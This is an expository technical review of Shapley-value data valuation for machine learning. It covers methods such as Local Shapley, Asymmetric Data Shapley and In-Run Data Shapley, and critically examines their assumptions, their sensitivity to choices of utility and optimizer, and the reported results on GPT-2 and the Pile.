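A method designed specifically to find label errors scored 0.42. Data Shapley was not the best method on any of the 15 datasets, but it did slightly better than Beta Shapley when Kwon and Zou removed the least valuable examples one by one. They say this is because removal starts from the full dataset, where contributions to large coalitions matter more.

The best weights therefore depend on the task, and the axioms no longer determine them. *Shapley-based Data Valuation for LLM Alignment via Sequential Preference Optimization* (2025) points out that a data value depends on the choice of weights as well as the choice of utility. Dividing a fixed payment also requires rescaling the values, which generally breaks additivity. Dropping efficiency is therefore less of a problem for cleaning data than for paying people.

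### Fewer training runs

Researchers have recently tried to get more information from each training run. In *Fast-DataShapley*, Sun, Xiong and colleagues (2025) train a second neural network that takes a test case and outputs a value for every training example. This network learns from models trained on random coalitions, using the same weighted regression as Kernel SHAP, and can then value the training data for a new test case immediately. To reduce the initial computation, they also propose training each model for only a few rounds or treating groups of examples as players. They report results 2.5 to 13.1 times better than those of earlier methods on a measure they devised. Because the network has one output for each training example, it cannot value examples added later.

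*Local Shapley* (2026) instead reduces the number of players. Yang, Chen and colleagues observe that a prediction often depends mainly on a few training examples, which they call its support set. For a decision tree, they use the examples that reach the same part of the tree as the test case. All other examples get a value of zero for that test case. An example outside the support set can affect the contribution of one inside it only by arriving first, which happens in half of all orders. The error in the inside example's value is therefore at most half the total influence of the outside examples on its contributions.

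Support sets for different test cases often overlap, so the method trains on each distinct coalition once and reuses the model wherever it applies. The table shows how many training runs each approach needed before its estimates settled:

| Model | All examples as players | Support sets only | Support sets with reuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted nearest neighbours | 1,126 million | 9.0 million | 0.9 million |
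| Decision tree | 2.8 million | 0.5 million | 0.2 million |
| Support vector machine | 81.7 million | 32 million | 0.4 million |
| Graph neural network | 28.2 million | 12.0 million | 1.7 million |

The local values had correlations of 0.52 to 0.84 with ordinary Data Shapley values. Some of the disagreement may come from noise in the ordinary values, which were estimates. But a support set can leave out examples that matter in smaller coalitions. In the three-example classifier, a support set of the two nearest examples gives values of 1, 0 and 0, the same as the leave-one-out values. For nearest neighbours, enlarging the support set from 10 examples to 20 raised the correlation from 0.84 to 0.90. Yang and colleagues warn that the approximation may be worse for deep networks, where every example can affect parameters that all predictions share. Another family of methods avoids retraining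 by following a single training run.

### What happens as contributors multiply

Tamine, Vono and colleagues (2026), in *An Asymptotic Analysis of the Shapley Value for Dataset Valuation*, study what happens to one contributor's value as more and more others join. They assume that a model's performance depends smoothly on the mix of data it learns from. If the contributor has $m$ records and the others have $\bar m$ on average, then joining $k$ others makes the contributor's data about $m/(k\bar m)$ of the total. The effect on performance is roughly this fraction times a number $g$, which measures how far the contributor's data differ from everyone else's in a useful direction. With $n$ contributors, averaging over coalition sizes gives

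$$\phi\approx\frac{m\,g}{\bar m}\cdot\frac{1}{n}\left(1+\frac12+\dots+\frac{1}{n-1}\right).$$

The sum grows like the logarithm of $n$, so the value shrinks like $\log n/n$. Going from 100 contributors to 1,000 divides a contributor's value by about 7. The error of an estimate must shrink faster than the value, or the estimate becomes useless. Tamine and colleagues show that guaranteeing this requires the number of sampled orders to grow faster than $n^2/(\log n)^2$. Going from 100 to 1,000 contributors then takes more than 40 times as many orders. In simulations, the error fell faster than this guarantee implies.

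The formula could replace sampling when there are very many contributors, but it relies on the strong assumption that performance depends only on the mix of data. Under that assumption, doubling the dataset by copying every record would not change performance. Tamine and colleagues acknowledge that complex training procedures may not fit their assumptions, and they tested the formula only on artificial data.

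### Data made from other data

Data Shapley treats all contributions alike, even when one was derived from another by copying it, generating synthetic examples from it or correcting its labels. Zheng, Huang and colleagues (2025) prove in *Rethinking Data Value* that if someone adds an exact copy of every contributor's data, the copies receive half of the total value. Duplicate features cause a similar problem when Shapley values are used to explain predictions.

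Their remedy, Asymmetric Data Shapley, resembles the asymmetric values that Frye and colleagues proposed for features. It groups the contributions according to how the model was produced and counts only the orders in which earlier groups come first. Within a group, all orders still have equal weight. Each group's total value is exactly what it adds to the groups before it.

Suppose a dataset raises a model's score by 60 points and a service that corrects its labels adds another 10. The service is worth nothing without data to correct, so Data Shapley gives 65 points to the dataset and 5 to the service. The asymmetric version gives them 60 and 10.

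Zheng and colleagues compared Data Shapley with the asymmetric version in 100 simulated markets. Under Data Shapley, adding one set of copies reduced the original data's share of the value to half, and adding a second set reduced it to a third. Under the asymmetric version, the original data kept all the value. The methods also differed when the added data were useful. New examples of an underrepresented class improved the model, but Data Shapley assigned them almost no value and assigned most of the improvement to the original data.

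The asymmetric version depends on reliable records of who created each dataset and what it was derived from, since a copier who passes as the original source would be paid as one. It can also reward contributors for being early. In another of Zheng and colleagues' examples, two people supply identical data for successive stages of training. The first dataset adds 5 points and the second adds 1, so the first person is credited with 5 and the second with 1. If the second dataset would also have added 5 points on its own, Data Shapley would give each person 3. The asymmetric split describes what happened during training, but if whoever ran the training chose the order, that choice alone determined who was paid more.

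## Choosing training data by Shapley value

One of the most common uses of data values is deciding what to train on. An engineer ranks the examples by Shapley value and keeps the top $k$. Ghorbani and Zou used Shapley values this way in 2019. Later studies disagree about whether the method beats picking examples at random.

The aim is to find the set of $k$ examples with the highest utility. Searching every set is infeasible, because 200 examples have about $9\times10^{58}$ subsets of size 100. Ranking examples by Shapley value avoids the search by assuming that a set's utility rises with the sum of its members' values. But a Shapley value averages an example's contribution over coalitions of every size and makeup, while the chosen examples will be used together in one coalition.

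Suppose two patient records, A and A′, are near-duplicates that describe a common type of patient, and a third record, B, describes a rarer type. A or A′ alone raises a model's score by 60 points, both together raise it by 62, and B always adds 20. A adds 60 points if it is added before A′ and 2 if it is added after, so its Shapley value is the average, 31. A′ also gets 31, and B gets 20. Choosing the two records with the highest Shapley values therefore selects A and A′, which raise the score by 62 points, although A and B would raise it by 80.

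The ranking A, B, A′ would give the best set of every size, but symmetry rules it out because A and A′ are interchangeable and must have equal values. Any method that satisfies symmetry and picks the best single record here will pick the wrong pair.

### Two datasets with the same values

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Data Shapley for Data Selection Tasks*, prove that Shapley values may not even show which of two datasets is better. In their example, three clients supply data to train a shared model, and the test cases come equally from three sources. In one scenario, each client has data from a different source. In the other, clients 1 and 2 have the same data from two of the sources, and client 3 has data from the third.

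| Coalition | Each client has a different source | Clients 1 and 2 have the same data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 alone, or 2 alone | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| 3 alone | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 1 and 2 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 1 and 3, or 2 and 3 | 2/3 | 1 |
| all three | 1 | 1 |
| **Shapley value of each client** | **1/3** | **1/3** |

The Shapley values are the same in both scenarios, but someone who can choose only two clients can pick any pair in the first scenario and should avoid pairing clients 1 and 2 in the second.

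The general theorem resembles Bilodeau and colleagues' result for features and follows from the same argument. For any two datasets, two utilities exist that produce the same Shapley values but rank the datasets in opposite orders. So in the worst case, someone who sees only the values can't pick the better dataset more reliably than by flipping a coin.

Such pairs of utilities exist because the Shapley formula reduces $2^n-1$ coalition scores to $n$ values. For any group $T$ of two or more examples, consider a game in which a coalition scores 1 if it contains exactly one member of $T$ and 0 otherwise. A member of $T$ adds 1 if it arrives first among the group and subtracts 1 if it arrives second. These are equally likely, so every Shapley value in this game is zero. Adding any multiple of the game to a utility therefore leaves the Shapley values unchanged. If the dataset has at least three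 examples, then for any two different subsets that are neither empty nor the full dataset, we can make either one score higher by choosing a suitable $T$ and multiple.

Changing the weights on coalition sizes does not solve the problem, because Wang and colleagues prove the same result for leave-one-out and Data Banzhaf. But the theorem covers any utility function, including many that no learning algorithm would produce. It also assumes the user has only the values, but anyone who estimated them by sampling has also scored thousands of coalitions, and those scores are direct evidence about which sets work well.

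### Why wrong labels are easier to find

The ranking does find the best set if every example is either good or bad and replacing a bad example with a good one never lowers the score, whatever else is in the coalition. The difference between a good example's Shapley value and a bad one's is an average of the changes in score from such replacements, so every good example ranks at least as high as every bad one. If there are $k$ good examples, the top $k$ are the best set of that size, because one can turn any other set of $k$ examples into this one through replacements that never lower the score.

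Wrongly labelled examples come close to meeting this condition. A wrong label usually does harm whichever other records are in the training set, so averaging over coalitions loses little information. The near-duplicates fail the condition because replacing A′ with B loses 40 points if no other record is present but gains 18 if A is present.

Finding wrong labels is also easier. It only requires separating good examples from bad ones, whereas choosing the best tenth of a clean dataset requires comparing good examples with each other, which is where overlap between examples matters most.

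Wang and colleagues also describe a class of utilities for which the top $k$ examples are the best set for every $k$:

$$v(S)=f\Big(w_0+\sum_{i\in S}w_i\Big),$$

where each example has a fixed weight $w_i$ and $f$ never decreases. An example with a larger weight is at least as good as one with a smaller weight in every coalition, so the Shapley values put the examples in the right order. The function $f$ allows for diminishing returns as the dataset grows, but the formula has no room for overlap between particular examples.

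Some real algorithms fit the formula if there is only one test case. In a kernel classifier, for example, each training example adds a weighted vote for one of two labels, and the prediction is correct if the right label gets more weight. Over many test cases, the utility is a sum of such functions, and the sum may not fit the formula. If A and A′ were duplicates, the utility would be 60 points for having at least one of them plus 20 points for having B, which doesn't fit the formula even though each term does. Additivity lets an engineer add up Shapley values over test cases, but the guarantee that holds for each test case may not hold for the sum.

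### Experiments with clean and mislabelled data

Wang and colleagues tested selection by Shapley value on seven datasets, using 200 training and 2,000 validation examples from each. They estimated the Shapley values from 40,000 coalition scores and compared the top-ranked examples with 50,000 random sets of the same size.

On clean data, the sets chosen by Data Shapley were only slightly better than the average random set, and sometimes worse. They were far worse than the best random set. When many of the examples were deliberately mislabeled, Data Shapley matched or beat the best random set. The results were similar for logistic regression and a small neural network.

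The researchers scored every set on the same 2,000 validation cases that they had used to calculate the Shapley values. The best of 50,000 random sets will have scored well partly by luck on those cases, so its lead over Data Shapley might shrink on new data. That luck does not explain why Data Shapley barely beat the average random set.

They also propose a way to predict whether the ranking will work. Their method fits a function of the form above to the coalition scores already collected, then measures the residual, the fraction of the variation in other scores that the function fails to explain. A small residual suggests that the ranking can be trusted. To test this, they made 200 versions of each dataset with up to half of the labels changed. Data Shapley chose better sets when the residual was lower. When the residual was high, the ranking still worked sometimes, which is consistent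 with the theory because Data Shapley can work for a utility outside the class. The residual was less reliable for comparing datasets from different fields.

The theoretical support for this check is weaker than the experimental support. Wang and colleagues prove that the best possible residual is at most

$$\frac{1-c}{1-\rho^2},$$

where $c$ is the correlation between the scores of a random coalition and an altered copy of it. To make the copy, one switches each example in or out with probability $(1-\rho)/2$. For a utility that just adds up fixed contributions, the true residual is zero. But $c$ then equals $\rho$, so the limit is $1/(1+\rho)$, which is always more than one half. No utility gives a lower limit for the same $\rho$, so the theorem can never guarantee a good fit.

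### Different measures of the same model

A ranking that works for one utility may change under another reasonable one. Suppose adding example A to an empty training set reduces a model's typical error from 10 to 8, and adding B instead reduces it to 9. If a third example, C, is already in the set, adding A brings the error to 4 and adding B instead brings it to 2. If the utility is the reduction in error, B's Shapley value is 0.5 higher than A's. If it is the reduction in squared error, A's is 2.5 higher than B's. The order of the examples changes even though both utilities always rank any two models the same way.

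*Semivalue-based data valuation is arbitrary and gameable* (Diehl and Wilson, 2025) examines several choices of this kind. One is how to value coalitions too small for normal training. For example, a standard regression with 100 inputs has no unique solution for fewer than 100 records. An analyst could use another kind of regression for those coalitions or treat them as worthless, and neither choice affects the model trained on all the data.

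They treated coalitions below a certain size as having no training data, and tried cutoffs of up to a tenth of the dataset. On credit data, the choice of cutoff could change the median example's payment by about five times the average payment, and some examples' payments by up to 15 times the average. Rankings by Data Banzhaf, which gives small coalitions little weight, were much more stable when the cutoff changed, but about as unstable as Data Shapley's when the performance measure changed.

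Across all the datasets and choices tested, 2% to 5% of examples could move into or out of the lowest-valued 10%, which is a large share for a filter that drops only 10% of the data.

Tamine, Vono and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impact of the Utility in Semivalue-based Data Valuation*, compared the whole rankings produced by different measures. They trained logistic regressions on 100 examples from each dataset and used the same random orders for every measure, so sampling differences could not explain the results. The table shows the correlations between rankings for six of their eight datasets. A correlation of 1 means the rankings are the same, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other. Log-loss is a measure that penalises confident mistakes.

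| Dataset | Accuracy and F1: Data Shapley | Accuracy and F1: Data Banzhaf | Accuracy and log-loss: Data Shapley | Accuracy and log-loss: Data Banzhaf |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast | 0.95 | 0.97 | −0.59 | 0.18 |
| Titanic | −0.19 | 0.94 | −0.53 | 0.14 |
| Credit | −0.47 | 0.87 | −0.59 | 0.38 |
| Wind | 0.81 | 0.99 | 0.67 | 0.26 |
| CPU | 0.59 | 0.86 | 0.55 | −0.53 |
| Pol | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.58 | −0.01 |

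On the credit data, an engineer who switched from accuracy to F1 would tend to drop the examples they had planned to keep. Data Banzhaf's rankings under accuracy and F1 usually agreed more closely. For Titanic, this is because accuracy and F1 agree most about contributions to middle-sized coalitions, which Data Banzhaf gives more weight to. Data Banzhaf had no such advantage with log-loss on the last three datasets. The test sets had only 50 cases, so larger ones might give steadier rankings.

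Tamine and colleagues also report how much the top-ranked lists overlap, which would be more relevant to selection, but those figures are inconsistent with the correlations. For the breast data, they report a 45% overlap between the top 50 examples under accuracy and F1. An overlap that small would require over 700 pairs of examples to change order between the two rankings, but a correlation of 0.95 allows only about 124.

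Their proposed remedy is to measure the sensitivity before relying on a ranking. For a classifier with two classes, accuracy, F1 and several other measures depend on two rates: how often the model correctly predicts "positive", and how often it predicts "positive" at all. Each example has a value for each rate, and these two values are its coordinates on a plot. Each performance measure corresponds approximately to a direction on the plot, and an example ranks higher the farther it lies in that direction. The sensitivity score is based on how far the direction can turn before a given number of pairs of examples swap order. Calculating the score takes no further training, but it does not cover log-loss, which caused some of the largest disagreements.

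### Noise in the validation data

The utility also depends on the validation cases, so changing them changes the values even if the training data, algorithm and performance measure stay the same. Shen, Yang and Liu (2026), in *Validation-Induced Shapley Shifts*, added random noise to the features of validation cases, as a data holder might do to protect privacy, and valued the training data with a version of the nearest-neighbour shortcut. As the noise increased, the values moved towards zero and fewer were positive.

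The noise gives a validation case different neighbours among the training examples. Near the boundary between two classes, those neighbours have mixed labels, so positive and negative contributions cancel and the values shrink. Away from the boundary, the values shrink less, but more training examples lose their positive values. In one test with two validation cases, both away from the boundary, the number of positive values fell by about 700. It fell by about 500 and 300 in the tests that included boundary cases.

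Uniform shrinkage would not change which examples rank highest. But a rule that keeps every example with a positive value would keep fewer examples, and a seller paid a fixed price per unit of value would earn less because of noise in the buyer's data.

Shen and colleagues propose rescaling the values separately for boundary and other cases, then shifting them until the right fraction is positive. On six real datasets, this brought the spread of values and the number of positive values close to those from clean validation data. This close match is expected, because the correction uses the clean results to set both quantities. Anyone who has the clean validation data could use the values computed from it instead.

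### Which examples get dropped

Data preparation can also change the rankings. In *A case for data valuation transparency via DValCards*, Naggita and LaChance (2025) deleted some entries from nine datasets and dealt with the gaps in 12 ways, such as inserting the column's average or discarding incomplete rows. In one comparison, two of these methods produced Data Shapley rankings with a correlation of only 0.32. One of them removed whole columns, a drastic change, and sampling error may explain some of the disagreement. Naggita and LaChance call the changes in ranking statistically significant, but they tested whether the rankings were related, not whether they differed.

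Their results on class balance are clearer. Keeping only the 80% of examples with the highest values made the classes less balanced in at least seven of the nine datasets under truncated Monte Carlo, and in all nine under Gradient Shapley, regardless of how they had filled the gaps. In a dataset of climate simulations, 91.3% of runs succeeded, and the rare failures tended to have lower values. A model can have high accuracy on such data even if it recognises few failures, so a filter based on accuracy may discard the cases that matter most to a user. A variant called class-wise Shapley, which separates an example's effect on its own class from its effect on the others, largely avoided this loss of balance.

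The effect on groups of people was less consistent. Dropping low-valued records reduced the share of women in a German credit dataset, but it made the age groups in a dataset of liver patients more balanced when the values were estimated by truncated Monte Carlo. Naggita and LaChance argue that such values are unsuitable for setting prices, partly because they can penalise people from small groups and because a buyer could lower the price by choosing how to prepare the data. They suggest that prices agreed in advance, without reference to a particular model, may often be fairer.

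For other uses, they propose publishing a "DValCard" with any set of data values. The card has six parts: an introduction, a flowchart showing when the valuation took place, the data, the valuation method, the resulting values, and a statement of ethical issues and recommendations. Their sample card covers 1,600 handwritten digits valued with Gradient Shapley. In it, they report that the discarded fifth contained too many 3s, 4s, 5s and 6s and that accuracy fell, and they advise against using these values to select data.

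A card like this would help keep an engineer from dropping the wrong examples, but it would do less to stop someone from choosing a utility that favours particular contributors. Diehl and Wilson show that finding such a utility can take little computation beyond what valuing the data already requires, and they warn that transparency may not be enough if the valuer can still choose the utility freely. They suggest having the people affected agree on the utility, keeping a record of how it was chosen, or setting standards for each field that limit the options.

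## Attributing one training run of a large model

Data Shapley needs many training runs, and even one run of a large model takes a lot of computation. GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model with 124 million parameters, takes about four days to train on one high-end graphics processor. At that rate, 1,000 runs would take about 11 years, and today's leading models are far larger.

Retraining measures how useful an example is on average to a learning algorithm, across models trained on different subsets. Someone who has deployed a model usually wants to know instead which examples shaped that particular model, given its starting weights and order of training data. The definition also leaves unclear whether engineers should adjust settings such as the learning rate for every subset, as they normally do for datasets of different sizes.

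*Data Shapley in One Training Run* (Wang, Mittal and colleagues, 2025) addresses both problems with In-Run Data Shapley, which treats each step of a single training run as a separate small game.

### A game at every step

Neural networks usually learn from small batches of examples. At step $t$, the model has parameters $w_t$, and each example $z$ in the batch $B_t$ has a gradient $g_z$, which measures how the loss (the model's error) on that example responds to each parameter. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) moves the parameters against these gradients, by an amount that depends on the learning rate $\eta_t$:

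$$w_{t+1}=w_t-\eta_t\sum_{z\in B_t}g_z.$$

The players are the examples in the batch. A coalition $S$ is worth the drop in loss on a validation example if only $S$ had contributed to this step:

$$v_t(S)=\ell_{\text{val}}(w_t)-\ell_{\text{val}}\Big(w_t-\eta_t\sum_{z\in S}g_z\Big).$$

(Wang and colleagues print the payoff with the opposite sign, but in their experiments they treat positive values as helpful, as here.)

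An example outside the batch is a dummy in that step and gets a value of zero. Because Shapley values are additive, one can sum an example's values over steps and validation examples. By efficiency, the total over all training examples is the drop in validation loss over the whole run.

Every game starts from the parameters that the real run reached, which depend on all the earlier data. The method therefore doesn't estimate how the model would have turned out if it had trained on $S$ alone from the beginning. This avoids retraining, but the resulting values have a different meaning from ordinary Data Shapley values.

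### Two approximations

A batch of 16 examples has 65,536 coalitions, too many to evaluate at every step. But a single step changes the parameters very little, so a simple formula can approximate the loss nearby. The first-order approximation treats the loss as a straight line. Writing $g_{\text{val}}$ for the validation example's gradient, the value of each training example is

$$\phi_z=\eta_t\,g_{\text{val}}\cdot g_z.$$

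The dot product is positive if the update from $z$ also lowers the validation loss.

The second-order approximation adds the curvature of the validation loss, a matrix $H$:

$$\phi_z=\eta_t\,g_{\text{val}}\cdot g_z-\frac{\eta_t^2}{2}\,g_z^{\top}H\sum_{j\in B_t}g_j.$$

The extra term accounts for interactions within the batch. If several examples push the parameters in the same direction, each one usually gets less credit.

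Suppose a model has two parameters, currently (2, 1), and the validation loss is half the sum of their squares. The validation gradient is then also (2, 1), and $H$ is the identity matrix. The learning rate is 0.1, and the batch contains example A, with gradient (3, 0), and example B, with gradient (1, −4).

| Examples used | New parameters | Validation loss | Actual drop | First-order estimate |
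|---|---|---|---|---|
| neither | (2, 1) | 2.5 | 0 | 0 |
| A | (1.7, 1) | 1.945 | 0.555 | 0.6 |
| B | (1.9, 1.4) | 2.785 | −0.285 | −0.2 |
| both | (1.6, 1.4) | 2.26 | 0.24 | 0.4 |

A lowers the loss by 0.555 if it comes first and by 0.525 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 0.54. B's Shapley value is −0.30. The second-order formula gives exactly these values because this loss has no higher-order terms. The first-order formula gives 0.6 for A and −0.2 for B.

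### What the axioms contribute

In the first-order game, A adds 0.6 whether or not B is present. Leave-one-out, Data Banzhaf and every other semivalue also give A 0.6, since each averages the same number. Crediting the examples in any fixed order gives A 0.6 as well. These rules differ only when players interact, and the first-order approximation removes all interactions.

Pruthi and colleagues had already proposed the same score in 2020 without using game theory. Their idealised method, TracIn-Ideal, adds up these gradient products over training, but they thought it required too much computation to be practical. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their first-order values are identical to TracIn-Ideal's scores. Their practical contribution is a fast way to calculate them.

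The choice of rule matters in the second-order game. Leave-one-out gives A 0.525 and B −0.315, which add up to 0.21 instead of 0.24. Data Banzhaf still agrees with Shapley, because the approximation contains interactions only between pairs, and both rules split each pair's interaction equally. In tests on GPT-2, including these interactions did not noticeably improve the estimates of how the loss changed.

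Wang and colleagues argue that the uniqueness of the Shapley value "eliminates the uncertainty and ambiguity" about which attribution framework to use. That claim is too strong, because the axioms single out the Shapley value only after a game has been chosen. Additivity justifies summing over steps, and efficiency makes the values sum to the change in loss, but neither is a reason to score examples one step at a time. In practice, even the total is only approximate. The first-order values above add up to 0.4, although the loss fell by 0.24. A smaller learning rate would narrow the gap.

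In-Run Data Shapley removes some of the arbitrary decisions that Diehl and Wilson criticise in *The Surprising Amount of Arbitrariness in Shapley-Value Data Valuation* (2025), such as how to train on a tiny subset. It also gives the same values every time for a given run, whereas sampling errors can give two interchangeable examples different values. But it introduces a new decision to credit each example only for its immediate effect.

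### Avoiding separate gradients

Both formulas require the gradient for each example, while ordinary training requires only the sum of these gradients. Computing them one at a time would lose the speed that graphics processors gain from handling a whole batch at once.

The solution, called the ghost dot-product, uses the structure of a neural network's layers. For one example, let $a$ be the inputs to a layer and $b$ the response of the loss to the layer's outputs. The gradient for the layer's weights contains every product of an entry of $a$ and an entry of $b$. The dot product of two such gradients therefore simplifies to

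$$(a_1\cdot a_2)(b_1\cdot b_2).$$

A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, but this calculation needs only two dot products of 1,000 terms each. Training already computes $a$ and $b$ for every example during backpropagation, the backward pass that produces the gradients. Adding the validation example to the same pass gives its $a$ and $b$ too, and the software then leaves that example out of the weight update.

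For text, the calculation compares every position in one example with every position in the other. With texts of 1,024 tokens, it saves memory only in layers with more than about 2.1 million weights. For smaller layers, it is better to form the gradients from $a$ and $b$, which still takes only one backward pass. The second-order formula requires an additional pass.

Wang and colleagues measured the training speed of GPT-2 small on one graphics processor:

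| Method | Examples per second |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 76.2 |
| First-order values, ghost method | 70.5 |
| Second-order values, ghost method | 34.4 |
| First-order values, separate gradients | 4.2 |
| Second-order values, separate gradients | 1.8 |

Computing first-order values thus slows training by about 7%. The paper's text describes the ghost methods as over 30 times faster than the direct ones, but these figures imply they are 17 to 19 times faster.

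To test the approximations, the researchers estimated the exact Shapley values for one step of GPT-2's training by sampling 1,000 orders of a 16-example batch. At a learning rate of 0.0006, the highest used in their training runs, the resulting rankings of examples had a correlation of 0.99 with the rankings from the formulas. The correlation fell to 0.79 at a much higher rate of 0.005. These tests show that the formulas approximate the Shapley values for a single step well, but they don't show whether those values predict what would happen if someone removed an example and retrained the model.

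### Cleaning a pretraining corpus

The main experiments used the Pile, a large public collection of text for training language models. Wang and colleagues trained GPT-2 small for 20,000 steps on a random part of it and valued every text the model saw. At 16 texts per step, that is 320,000 texts, or at most about 330 million tokens.

About 16% of the texts had negative second-order values, although the Pile's creators had already filtered it. Some were plainly useless, such as long strings of digits or medical archive documents that contained only spaces. Others looked normal, and may have had negative values because they differed from the validation texts.

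The researchers then removed the texts with negative values and trained a new model on the rest. It reached a test loss of 3.75 in about 25% fewer steps than the original. Filtering with influence functions, which estimate leave-one-out effects from the final model, also reduced the number of steps, but by slightly less. Results were similar for Pythia-410M, an open model with 410 million parameters.

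This is good evidence that the values can identify harmful text. But the saving doesn't make up for the first run unless someone reuses the cleaned data or trains a second model to recognise bad text elsewhere.

In another experiment, the researchers tracked the values over the first 10,000 steps, using a mathematical text for validation. Papers from arXiv received far more credit than their share of the corpus would suggest. The values for general web pages were positive in the first few steps, then turned negative, and ended near zero. The researchers suggest that the model learns basic grammar and common knowledge from general text early on, after which specialised text matters more.

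### Does influence justify a royalty?

Wang and colleagues also tested whether a training text gets credit for outputs that don't copy it. They chose three training texts, asked GPT-4 to write increasingly different versions of each, and used these versions as validation examples. The table shows the average rank of the original among 320,000 training texts, where 1 is the most valuable. BM25 is a standard search method that compares the words in two texts.

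| Validation text | In-Run, second-order | Influence functions | BM25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contains part of the original | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Paraphrase | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Heavy paraphrase | 32 | 39.3 | 1.6 |
| Similar topic | 141.6 | 292 | 20,917.3 |

In one case, the original was a Wikipedia passage about a Malaysian band, and the text on a similar topic was a story about a classical violinist who discovers jazz. The researchers conclude that copyright holders should receive compensation even when a model's output does not resemble their work.

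The results support a narrower claim, that a text can rank highly without sharing much wording with the output. A rank does not show how much credit a text gets, and thousands of other texts may together account for nearly all of the credit. The wording was also sometimes more similar than the violinist story suggests. One original, about Barack Obama's election, and the supposedly unrelated essay about same-sex marriage both begin with "The morning after" and then quote a New York Times headline. Finally, GPT-4 wrote the outputs, not the model whose training data the researchers valued. The ranking cannot settle whether influence of this kind should earn a royalty, which is a legal and ethical question.

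In-Run values are not always better than word matching at finding related text. In a separate test, the researchers took validation texts from each of 16 parts of the Pile and looked for training texts from the same part. BM25, a word-matching method, did better than the second-order In-Run values on 11 parts and worse on four.

### Comparison with retraining

Wang and colleagues compared their method with retraining-based Data Shapley on a problem small enough to run both. They trained an image classifier on 1,000 pictures, 10% of them mislabelled, and used 1,000 training runs to estimate the retraining-based values. In the table, the score for finding wrong labels is the chance that a mislabelled picture ranks below a correctly labelled one. The last two columns show the accuracy of a model trained only on the highest-ranked pictures.

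| Method | Finding wrong labels | Keeping the top 20% | Keeping the top 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.50 | 35.0% | 55.9% |
| Data Shapley with retraining | 0.58 | 31.7% | 57.0% |
| In-Run, second-order | 0.68 | 34.2% | 58.0% |
| Influence functions | 0.65 | 32.0% | 58.0% |
| Nearest-neighbour shortcut | 0.76 | 35.4% | 56.3% |

The In-Run values were more useful than the values from retraining, probably because 1,000 noisy training runs are too few to value 1,000 pictures well. But using the In-Run values to choose a small training set still worked no better than choosing one at random.

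The table compares how useful the two methods' values are, not how closely they agree. If the methods assigned very different values to the same example, these tests could not show whether In-Run Data Shapley was wrong or was correctly describing one particular run.

### The order of training

The methods differ systematically because their games have different starting points. Suppose a model has one parameter, which starts at 0, and the training and validation losses are both half the squared distance between the parameter and 1. Training takes two steps, each on one of two identical examples, and each step moves the parameter half of the remaining distance to 1. The parameter goes from 0 to 0.5 and then to 0.75, so the loss falls from 0.5 to 0.125 and then to 0.031.

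In-Run Data Shapley gives the first copy 0.375 and the second 0.094. But skipping either step would leave the parameter at 0.5, so the copies matter equally to the final model, and retraining-based Data Shapley would give each 0.234. The copies are players in games with different starting points, so the In-Run values do not violate symmetry. However, a payment scheme based on these values would pay more for whichever copy was used first in training.

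Wang and colleagues observe the same pattern in GPT-2, where average values shrink towards zero as training progresses. They present this as information that retraining cannot provide. It is useful for studying how a model learns, but much less useful for deciding what each text contributed to the finished model.

A related method measures the effect on the finished model directly. Wang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence*, consider removing an example from the step $s$ that used it and then continuing with the same later batches. They approximate the resulting rise in the final validation loss as

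$$\eta_s\,g_{\text{val}}^{\top}\left[\prod_{k=s+1}^{T-1}(I-\eta_kH_k)\right]g_z,$$

where $g_{\text{val}}$ now comes from the final model, $I$ is the identity matrix and $H_k$ is the curvature of the training loss at step $k$. The product in brackets tracks how later steps change the example's effect. For example, an early text about quantum computing matters less to the final model if many later texts teach the same things.

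Everything in the formula except $g_{\text{val}}$ can be stored as one vector per training example, called a data value embedding. A user can then calculate the values for any new output after training. In-Run Data Shapley, by contrast, needs the validation data before training starts. One can save some intermediate versions of the model and calculate the values from those later, but the results may depend heavily on which versions are saved.

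For Pythia-410M trained on 1% of the Pile, influence on the final model was high very briefly at the start, stayed low for a long period, and rose again towards the end. This late rise is consistent with the shrinking In-Run values because late steps reduce the loss only a little, but few later steps remain to overwrite their effect.

The finding is also useful in practice, because choosing good batches only in the early and late phases, which together make up less than half of training, improved the model about as much as choosing them throughout. Choosing them only in the first 4% of training gave about half the improvement.

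However, this method estimates leave-one-out effects, not Shapley values, so it undervalues duplicates. In the example with two copies, removing either one raises the loss by 0.094, which is the effect the method tries to estimate. Together, the copies would get credit for only 0.188 of a total improvement of 0.469.

### From SGD to Adam

The formulas for In-Run Data Shapley assume SGD, but developers train most modern models with Adam or its variants. Wang and colleagues trained their language models with AdamW, one of these variants, but calculated the values as if they had used SGD.

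Adam keeps a running average of past gradients, $m_t$, and another of their squares, $s_t$. It updates each parameter by

$$-\eta_t\,\frac{m_t}{\sqrt{s_t}+\epsilon},$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small number that prevents division by zero. A parameter whose gradients are usually large therefore moves less than it would under SGD. An example's effect depends on earlier batches through both averages, and the square root means that the effects of several examples no longer simply add up.

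*In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) holds the averages from earlier steps fixed and scores each example using the Adam update it would produce. The score is the dot product of that update with the validation gradient, with the sign chosen so that helpful examples score positively. A linear approximation replaces the square-root term, which makes a version of the ghost method possible. On GPT-2 small, training with this method ran at 95% of normal speed and used almost no extra memory.

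This makes the game additive by construction, so the earlier point about the axioms applies here too. The scores may not add up to the actual drop in loss, because an Adam step combines the gradients from the whole batch before rescaling them.

Within one Adam run, the new scores had a correlation of over 0.99 with the measured effects of single Adam steps, compared with 0.84 for the SGD formula. The paper's summary gives a much lower figure of 0.11 for SGD, which seems to come from comparing scores from separate SGD and Adam runs. The scores in the original experiments with the Pile were therefore probably rough but not meaningless.

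Ding and colleagues also estimated ordinary Data Shapley values by retraining, once with SGD and once with Adam. The two sets of values had a correlation of only 0.06. Some of the disagreement may be noise from retraining. If most of it is real, payments based on these values would depend on the choice of optimizer, which data contributors neither see nor control.

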